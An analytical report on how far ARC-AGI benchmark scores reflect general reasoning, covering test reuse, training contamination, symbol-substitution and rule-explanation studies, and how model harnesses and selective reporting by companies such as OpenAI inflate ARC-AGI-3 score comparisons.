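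In 2024 Chollet and colleagues found that brute-force search and program-writing with language models both scored around 40% with similar computing budgets. An early record in that range therefore doesn't show whether a system forms ideas about a puzzle or tries everything. MindsAI's 55.5% is better evidence, but subtracting 49 from it wouldn't give the percentage of tasks that MindsAI solved and brute force didn't. That percentage may be much higher, because MindsAI may have missed some tasks that brute force solved.

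Attention didn't cause this flaw. Chollet wrote the tasks in 2019, and they were just as vulnerable before anyone offered $1 million.

### What other contests show about reused tests

Four contests used the same private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so in theory the leading scores could contain large errors. Two large studies from 2019 suggest that such reuse usually does less harm than theory allows.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 Kaggle contests. Entrants could check their scores on a public leaderboard as often as the rules allowed, but the final ranking used data on which nobody had received scores. If teams had been fitting their systems to the leaderboard, their final scores should have been clearly worse than their public ones. The researchers found little sign of substantial overfitting.

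Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the photo-recognition test, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photos. The researchers concluded that the new photos were probably slightly harder. If a decade of reuse had caused overfitting to the old photos, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, an improvement on the old set generally came with a larger improvement on the new set, and the models that did best on the old photos also did best on the new ones.

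The 2025 ARC Prize allows a similar small check. According to Chollet and colleagues, its running leaderboard and final ranking used separate sets of 120 tasks each, matched for how hard humans find them. MindsAI's high score was 15.42%, presumably from the running leaderboard, and its final score was 12.64%. The gap of 2.8 points is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

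These findings make it less likely that reusing the test set inflated ARC-AGI scores by much. They are less reassuring for ARC-AGI-1 than for most contests, because its test set has only 100 tasks. They also don't show whether training on similar puzzles raised scores. A new test set built by the same method as the original, like Recht's, wouldn't reveal this, because a system trained on that type of puzzle would have the same advantage on both sets.

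### The same systems on harder versions

New versions of ARC-AGI allow a different comparison because the designers changed what the tasks demand. In the table, the first four rows, from May 2025, are from Chollet and colleagues. The next two are from *ARC Prize 2025*, and the last three, from early 2026, are from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). Some results come from different task sets, so small differences mean little.

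| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber, 2020 contest winner | 17% | 1.6% |
| the ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 56% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% |

Vahdati and colleagues, who surveyed 82 approaches, report that scores fall by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 whatever the method. They take this as a sign that all current systems struggle to combine rules. The leading models don't fit that factor well. o3's score fell by a factor of nearly 18, while Gemini 3 Deep Think lost only about an eighth of its score. (Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, so the exact factor for o3 means little.)

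Scores could have fallen because the systems overfitted, learning tricks that work on ARC-AGI-1 and fail elsewhere. They could also have fallen because the tasks were harder and the systems had real ability, but not enough to solve them.

CompressARC helps to separate these explanations. It is a network with only 76,000 weights that starts from random values and trains on a single puzzle. It can't have learned anything from other puzzles, yet its score still fell from 20% to 4%. Its designers may have shaped the network to suit the older puzzles, but a score can evidently fall steeply even when the model hasn't practiced on the old test.

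Harder tasks alone could also produce the odd pattern among the large models. Suppose solving an ARC-AGI-2 task were like solving five ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row. A system that solves 53% of the old tasks, like o3, would solve 0.53⁵, or about 4%, of the new ones, while a system that solves 96% of the old tasks would solve 82%. The same calculation gives 70% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 61% for GPT-5.2 Pro, not far from their real scores. The only reason for choosing five is that it fits these scores, and the calculation underestimates the small specialised systems. Even so, a fall from 53% to 3% needn't mean that the 53% overstated the system's reasoning ability.

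Results from people support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report says that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives a lower average for the newer tasks, 2.7 minutes, but that is still several times longer than for the older ones. Accuracy may have fallen too. Vahdati and colleagues put the average person at 77% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives 64% for the older tasks, which would mean accuracy barely fell. So people mostly coped with the harder puzzles by taking longer, which the models of early 2025 couldn't do nearly as well.

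The break was sharper with ARC-AGI-3. On the semi-private games at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The scoring is harsh, but these results are low mainly because the models finished few levels. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. With five levels per game, a model would average about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of one game in 13, at human speed.

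A model that scores 93% and 68.8% on puzzles but 0.5% on games hasn't learned to reason in a way that works everywhere, which is a fair objection to treating the puzzle scores as a measure of general intelligence. The gap is weaker evidence that the puzzle scores were overfit, because the games also require exploration, memory over many moves and guessing the goal, none of which the puzzles tested.

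Each version has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in November 2019, and o3 became the first system to pass 85% on its hidden tasks in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Deep Think was within half a point of 85% by February 2026. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the easier public games of ARC-AGI-3 by July 2026. The best contest entry reached 72.56% on the hidden games in December. Greater attention probably sped this up. But AI models also improved quickly at programming and mathematics over the same period, so scores on ARC-AGI-2 might have risen nearly as fast with less attention.

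### How much practice went into the scores

The most direct evidence of preparation is the training material that contestants have published. One collection, available in 2024, contains 400,000 ARC-like tasks. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models generated them from descriptions of about 40% of the original training tasks. That is around 160 puzzles, with 2,500 generated tasks for each. Some of the generated tasks appear to be faulty. A tool called RE-ARC keeps the rules of the 400 training tasks and generates as many new examples of each as a developer wants.

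NVARC's winning 2025 system scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 2.5% for the ARChitects' 2024 entry it was based on. Some of that gain surely came from training on generated puzzles. But NVARC also changed other parts of the system, so the contest score doesn't show how many of the 21.5 points came from the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on how practice affects scores. They trained VARC, a network with only 18 million weights, from scratch on three examples of each of 1,600 new tasks, then tested it on ten further inputs per task. It got 17.6% of the inputs right. When they trained it on 24 examples of each task instead of three, its score on the same inputs rose to 77.4%. That was higher than the score of any large reasoning model they tested. The best of those models scored 63.5% after seeing three examples.

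The experiment shows how far a score can rise through practice alone. It doesn't show that the small network became a better reasoner than the large ones. By Chollet's definition, the network may not have become more intelligent at all, because it needed eight times the experience to reach its new skill. It also trained on extra examples of exactly the rules in the test, which is more help than a developer could get for hidden tasks.

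For commercial models, the evidence is less direct. When ARC Prize tests a model, it sends each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, and its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In December 2025 ARC Prize published a fragment of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that read "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". ARC's usual display gives 3 and 6 those colours.

The model is unlikely to have guessed both colours correctly. Other common numberings don't explain the match either. In the standard codes for coloured text in a computer terminal, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model must have learned ARC's colours in training and recognised the format from the digits alone.

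The model could have learned the colour code without training on a large set of tasks, because the code appears in public software, papers and discussions of the puzzles. The fragment is no evidence that hidden tasks leaked, and we can't tell from it whether Google added ARC material on purpose. Knowing that 3 is green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2025* the organisers acknowledge that they can't say how much such familiarity raised the scores.

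The evidence is firmer for Anthropic. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites the company's own documentation to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on ARC-AGI-1 training data, so OpenAI isn't the only lab known to have included the public tasks. Beger and colleagues think other leading models have probably had similar exposure.

### Changing how the puzzles look

If a model has grown used to ARC's format, a change that doesn't affect the logic of the puzzles should lower its score. Beger and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2 by replacing each digit with a symbol, for example 0 with an exclamation mark and 1 with a question mark. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so the new symbols carry the same information. They ran the public evaluation tasks twice in each form.

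| Tasks | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The average fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has made models overfit to the digits. That is plausible, but some of the loss may be unrelated to ARC, because models also see far more grids of digits than of punctuation in ordinary data. The researchers tested only one model and call the study preliminary.

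After the change, GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, in a form that was probably new to it. Some of this score could come from memory of public tasks, if the model could translate the symbols back. Even so, the score is hard to explain if the model's ability was mostly recognising a familiar format.

### Asking models for their rules

Beger and colleagues belong to a group around Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute that has studied ARC-like puzzles for years. The group often uses ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023), an early study using ConceptARC, found that GPT-4 fell well short of people.

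The scores were very different by 2025. Beger and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. With medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77% right, compared with 73% for people. But the researchers also asked each model to state its rule in words, then sorted the rules by hand according to whether they captured the intended idea, fit the examples through some other pattern, or did not fit them.

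In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person stated the rule that way. Gemini instead wrote a rule to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule happened to fit the examples, but the colour numbers are meaningless labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

When o3 had access to programming tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. If the models actually used these rules, a good part of their score came from patterns that would fail on a slightly different puzzle.

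The comparison with people has weaknesses. The researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. Sorting the rules also required judgement, though four annotators agreed about 85% of the time on a sample. People saw coloured pictures while the models read digits, and a person given rows of digits might also notice patterns in the numbers.

Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 worked from pictures, it got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%, so it sometimes understood the puzzle and then failed to draw the answer. Output scores therefore depend on at least two abilities, finding the rule and producing the grid accurately, and a higher score on text grids may partly reflect the second.

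### New tasks for old concepts

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so models may have trained on it too. Mondorf and colleagues built a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They checked 1,600 of these puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. They tested eight models whose weights anyone can download.

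The models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The drop could come from contamination, which Mondorf and colleagues say they can't rule out, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For counting puzzles in the old set, the solver usually draws a simple bar whose length gives the answer, while the new set requires laying coloured stripes over the original grid, which leaves more room for mistakes. The models kept roughly the same order on both sets, much as Recht's did on new photos. That counts against a few of them having memorised the old puzzles, though all of them could have benefited from contamination to a similar degree.

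Each new task has ten test inputs, so it can test whether a model has grasped the rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one input in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. Someone who understands a rule should be able to apply it to all ten inputs, so the model often seems not to have grasped the rule.

But some of this may come from occasional errors in applying the right rule. A model that always found the rule but made a mistake on 5% of grids would solve all ten inputs in only 60% of tasks. If Qwen had an independent 63% chance on every input, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. Its actual rate of 23% suggests that it could apply a fair number of rules reliably, and many others only partly or unreliably.

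Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen's internal activity just after it had processed a task's examples, and compared this activity across tasks that call for various actions, such as moving or recolouring objects. In 73% of comparisons, the activity for a task was closer to that for a task with the same action than to that for a task with a different one. Chance would give 50%. The figure was still 72% when they compared only tasks that looked alike. Models therefore seem to represent something more abstract than a task's appearance, but the researchers didn't test whether the models use these representations to find their answers.

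### Using one rule in five ways

Beger and colleagues took a different approach to the same question in *PotARCin*. They reasoned that a person who has understood a puzzle can do more with its rule than fill in one grid. They gave five leading models the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and asked them to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
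- invent a new example;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The models produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of tasks, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time.

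A model with a higher score on ordinary output grids was not always better at using the rules. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4%, compared with 72.9% for MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five tests on 38.6% of tasks, while MiniMax did so on 20.6%.

The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, that no model could have seen. Each model passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on most measures, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten it by about 21 points on the public tasks. Gemini may have benefited more from familiarity with the public tasks, which would fit the colour evidence from its sister model. But Claude also used far more tokens on the new tasks, so its better results may just be due to longer reasoning.

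Beger and colleagues estimate that P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1, so overfitting can't fully explain the low scores on it. They have little evidence about its difficulty. Two or three team members tried each task, and the team kept it if at least one produced the right output. They didn't give the five extra tests to ordinary people, who might also find it hard to write a program for a rule they understand.

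## One model, two scores: the software around the model

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on its harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, apparently because the second let it keep more of what it had worked out.

### What the model receives on each turn

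OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how ARC Prize's standard harness worked in July 2026. Each turn went roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current picture as text, with a code for each cell's colour, along with the current level but not the score.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and a brief note.
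3. The harness carries out the action and deletes the private reasoning. It keeps a record of the pictures, moves and notes.
4. On the next turn the model receives this record with the new picture. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

Suppose that in a game a grey switch opens a red door, but only while a block stands next to it, and the model works this out on move 5. On move 6 it can still see that it pressed the switch and the door changed, but it has to work out the connection again unless it wrote the explanation in its note. By move 60 the picture from move 5 has probably gone, because each 64-by-64 picture has 4,096 cells and 175,000 characters hold only about 42 pictures. Games often last much longer than 60 moves, and an efficient agent built by NVIDIA averaged about 265 actions per public game.

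Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in the conversation, so its conclusions from move 5 are still available on move 6. When a conversation grows too long, compaction replaces the older part with a summary, whereas the standard harness would cut that part off. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledges that each compaction summary can leave out important details, such as why an earlier fix failed. It introduces an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier conversation instead.

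### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Researchers at OpenAI found this puzzling, since Sol had finished commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed. They read through its attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. They then ran Sol on the 25 public games, both in the standard harness and in a version that retained reasoning and used compaction.

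| Harness | Games | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
| Standard | public | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | public | 38.3% |

The two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the same games and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. Sol needed less reasoning before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI published a score only for the two settings together, so it isn't clear which helped more.

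For comparison, OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average is well below 100% because ARC Prize sets each level's baseline using only the people who completed it.

OpenAI had a motive to find fault with the harness. Five days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2%, almost four times Sol's official score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presents Sol's 38.3% as beating that record, but Sol got that score on the public games, which are easier than the hidden, semi-private games ARC Prize uses for official scores. In the standard harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5.

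The criticism of the harness was still reasonable, and Chollet largely accepted it. According to The Decoder, he ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He didn't object to general settings that a company offers all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged testing companies' models with different settings made comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

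### The GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and ARC Prize published its test results the same day. It had run the model on the semi-private games in the standard harness and with a provider adapter that used OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. It also varied the reasoning effort, with these results (costs to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
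|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Both harnesses produced record scores. (Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit that still appears in the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, so the organisers have evidently relaxed it.)

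The o3 preview scored higher in 2024 when OpenAI spent far more on computing, but Astra's higher score cost less than its lower one. In the standard harness, even the runs at higher effort cost less, because Astra finished games in fewer actions, so ARC Prize sent fewer requests. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter, on the 167 combinations of game and effort level it solved in both harnesses.

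With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than its best score in the standard harness, which used maximum effort. TNW concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, which seems right for this model on these games. If the "none" setting does what its name suggests, Astra wrote little or no private reasoning for the adapter to retain, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping a better record of the game.

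ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also saw the model turn unfamiliar games into logical rules and invent a shorthand for keeping track of them. A player working out the game should do this, but a model could also have learned the habit by practising on similar games.

OpenAI chose to publicise the 99.9% score. Its launch page states near the top that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has almost no room left to measure improvement. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a press briefing that day that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman ended the briefing with the words quoted in the article's title.

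TNW writes that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. That probably overstates the score's role, since Axios quotes nothing from Brockman about ARC-AGI. OpenAI and ARC Prize also define AGI differently. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Doing well at short puzzle games is at best indirect evidence of AGI under either definition.

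ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence to call it AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas real-world problems are often much less predictable and clearly defined.

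The games had lasted less than six months. In *GPT-6 Astra*, an online discussion that kibae started, mvkel quotes Chollet as expecting a leading model to saturate them "in about a year", depending on how much companies explicitly targeted them. It is unclear whether OpenAI targeted them. According to a footnote on its launch page, the harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this leaves open what OpenAI trained the model on.

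### Why 99.9% against 7.8% misleads

A table on OpenAI's launch page lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Astra ran with the adapter, and the other two ran with the standard harness. The footnote gives Astra's settings but omits that the other models ran without them.

Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's July post, conceded in the online discussion that the comparison with Sol wasn't like for like. He explained that OpenAI had no score for Sol on the hidden games with the new settings, and guessed that it would be roughly 30%. With his estimate, the scores look like this:

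| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The launch page shows Astra beating Sol by 92 points. The gap is 55 points in the standard harness and about 70 with the company's settings. The improvement was very large by either measure, but the launch page exaggerated it by about 22 to 37 points. It also made the change look more sudden than it was. Sol could probably have scored far more than 7.8% if the harness had let it remember what it was doing, but a reader would conclude that OpenAI's models could hardly play the games in July and played them almost perfectly in September.

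OpenAI could have avoided this by printing 62.7% beside the other two scores, with 99.9% as an additional result. It had a commercial reason to prefer 99.9%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, notes that leading these rankings can help a company win customers and hire researchers, and that OpenAI may go public in 2027. A comparison like this can mislead people without any falsified scores, because the company picks the setup that suits its new model, its rivals' scores come from another setup, and the explanation is in a footnote that most people won't read.

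Journalists then spread the comparison. TNW admits that its launch coverage set 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that a follow-up article described human parity on the same basis. ARC Prize promised to label the harness for each score on its leaderboard, but its *Results* page, which covers models up to November 2026, gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. The page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, so readers could easily make the same misleading comparison from the organisers' own table.

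Forlini also found that OpenAI had changed the score before publication. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches its score at high effort. OpenAI says on its page that it reports the best score at any effort level. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get a higher number for their marketing, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". OpenAI answered that it always checks results before publication and that most vary by a few points. The change hardly matters for ARC-AGI-3, because it is smaller than the 1.8 points that one of the 55 semi-private games is worth, and the choice of harness made a difference nearly 30 times as large.

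### Harnesses built by outsiders

Other groups have raised models' scores with more elaborate harnesses. Poetiq set an ARC-AGI-2 record in December 2025, before its fundraising, by building a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

Poetiq's system raised Gemini's score by 23 points and its cost 38-fold. In a run over 100 tasks, Gemini alone would solve 31 for $81, or about $2.60 each. Poetiq's system would solve 54 for $3,100, so each of the 23 extra solutions would cost about $131. The result is still legitimate, since Gemini evidently could solve those puzzles given enough chances to check and revise its work. OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, raised Astra's score and lowered the cost.

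The puzzles don't require a model to remember previous moves, but in the games, outside harnesses can help with memory as well as checking. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness called Schema. It has a model first decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves.

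With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. It had scored 13.3% on the same games in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, so memory explains only part of what a harness can add. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%.

Schema's scores benefit from a generous retry rule. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a stronger model or higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. This would raise the average even if the model and reasoning effort stayed the same. Suppose a system scores 100 on a game half the time and 40 the other half. It averages 70 over single runs, but if it gets a second try after each 40 and keeps the better score, it averages 85.

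In August 2026 NVIDIA reported a score of 100% on the public games with a system called AVO, running Claude Opus 5. It finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up software for its own chips, a task on which it ran for seven days without a break. AVO keeps a lasting memory of what it has tried, and a supervisor program steps in when the main agent stops making progress or repeats itself. For the games, NVIDIA kept the agent and changed the tools it used to see and act. NVIDIA takes the result as a sign that software built for long tasks carries over from one kind of work to another.

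In the subheading of its article, NVIDIA states that AVO raised Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". Further down, it warns readers not to treat the difference as a measurement of what AVO contributed, because the reasoning setting and the test setup also differed. The 30% is the official score at high effort, as listed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), whereas AVO played the public games. TNW nevertheless reported that NVIDIA had taken Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, while criticising OpenAI in the same article for mixing test conditions.

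Neither Schema nor AVO has a published score on the hidden games, so we can't tell from their results how well the harnesses work on games their developers haven't seen. This is a serious gap, because a harness can suit some games and be useless on others. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report gives an example from a team at Duke University. On a version of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the team's harness and 97.1% with it. On another public game, it scored 0% both ways.

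### A common harness or the company's own

ARC Prize uses a plain harness to compare models under equal conditions and make their weaknesses easy to see. A plain harness also limits how much the engineers' own understanding can affect the score. Chollet argued in 2019 that a chess program's skill mainly reflects its programmers' intelligence, and the same applies to a harness containing advice on how to play ARC-AGI-3. If each company brings its own harness, a higher score may just mean that the company had better engineers working on the test.

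But equal conditions can still favour some models. The standard harness helps models that write good notes to themselves and handicaps models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. OpenAI also argued that ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface. The Decoder describes an unresolved dispute over whether that interface lacked features that Anthropic's models already had. If it did, even the July comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was unequal.

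The human baseline is another reason to let models keep their reasoning from one move to the next. The people who set it could remember what they were thinking on the previous move, and nobody would expect them to play well without that memory. Since the score compares a model's actions with theirs, it seems odd to make the model start its reasoning afresh on every move. The best argument for doing so is that choosing what to write down is a useful skill, but the score then partly measures note-taking.

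A company's own harness is closer to what customers get, but not identical. OpenAI warns that its test setup may produce slightly different results from ChatGPT, and it reports the score from whichever effort level did best. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. That is true for developers who buy access to the model and build their own software around it, although they can switch on the same two settings. People who use ChatGPT or Codex get a model and a harness together, so 62.7% would underestimate what Astra can do for them.

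Chollet's distinction between general settings and software made for the benchmark is probably the best rule available. OpenAI's adapter passes, since retained reasoning and compaction are useful in any long task. Schema seems to fail, because its designers built it around the way ARC-AGI-3 presents its games. AVO is harder to classify because NVIDIA developed the agent for other work but took several features of its game interface from VISTA, a harness that others had already used to complete the public games.

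### Scores at the end of 2026

By December 2026 several leading models scored nearly perfectly with a provider adapter and much lower without it. The standard scores in the table for the three newer models come from Faisal, as do the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness. It can't be the standard one, because Fable scored 81.2% with that.

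| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.9% | 62.7% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% (presumably) | 81.2% | 16.5 |

The choice of harness changes which company is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but Fable leads by 11 points in the standard harness. Argon and Fable are 31 points apart without their companies' features and almost level when those features are switched on. A company could accurately advertise whichever result favored its model.

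The adapter scores no longer separate the best models, which are all within three points of the maximum. The standard harness still shows large differences and leaves room for improvement, so the organisers have good reason to keep using it. Those differences may mean that Fable is better at working out unfamiliar games, or just that it writes better notes when the harness deletes its reasoning. If companies start competing on the standard score, they could train their models to write notes for this harness, which would raise scores without making the models better at games when their reasoning is kept.

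A common harness with a better memory might give a fairer comparison. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 paper track with a system that records everything the model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code. ARC Prize could give every company's model the same kind of searchable record without relying on any company's private features.

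## Do higher ARC-AGI scores go with wider ability?

A better harness would make ARC-AGI scores easier to compare, but most people care about the scores because they expect a model that does well on the puzzles and games to reason well elsewhere. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what its designers claim. ARC-AGI would lack validity as a test of general reasoning if narrow systems got high scores or broadly capable systems got low ones, and both have happened.

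Chollet draws a weaker conclusion from a high score than from a low one. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He wrote that a system that fails it has almost no ability to adapt, while one that passes has some, though passing is little guide to how much. Narrow systems with high scores are therefore a bigger problem for companies that advertise their scores than for Chollet.

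### High scores from narrow systems

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) won first prize for papers in 2025. It reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can write essays and computer programs, scored lower on ARC-AGI-2, at 4.9%.

The model solves a puzzle by revising a draft:

1. The network receives the input grid, a draft of the output grid and a block of numbers that serves as scratch memory.
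2. It updates the memory six times, each time using the input, the draft and whatever the memory already holds.
3. It uses the memory to revise the draft once.
4. It goes through steps 2 and 3 three times, which completes a round. The next round starts from the latest draft and memory, and there are up to 16 rounds.

During training, a program compares the draft with the correct answer after each round and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve a poor draft. The network has only two layers, but it can work through a long calculation because it runs 21 times per round, which amounts to 42 layers of computation per round and 672 over sixteen rounds.

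The model learns only to revise grids. It takes in and produces a fixed set of symbols, so it can't answer questions or write programs. Even Sudoku needed a separately trained network. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best Sudoku network had a different design, with 5 million weights, and solved 87% of a set of very hard puzzles after training on about 1,000.

The figure of 7 million weights also leaves out the Tiny Recursive Model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for particular items. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde objects that these embeddings add more than 100 million trained weights and make the model more like a lookup table.

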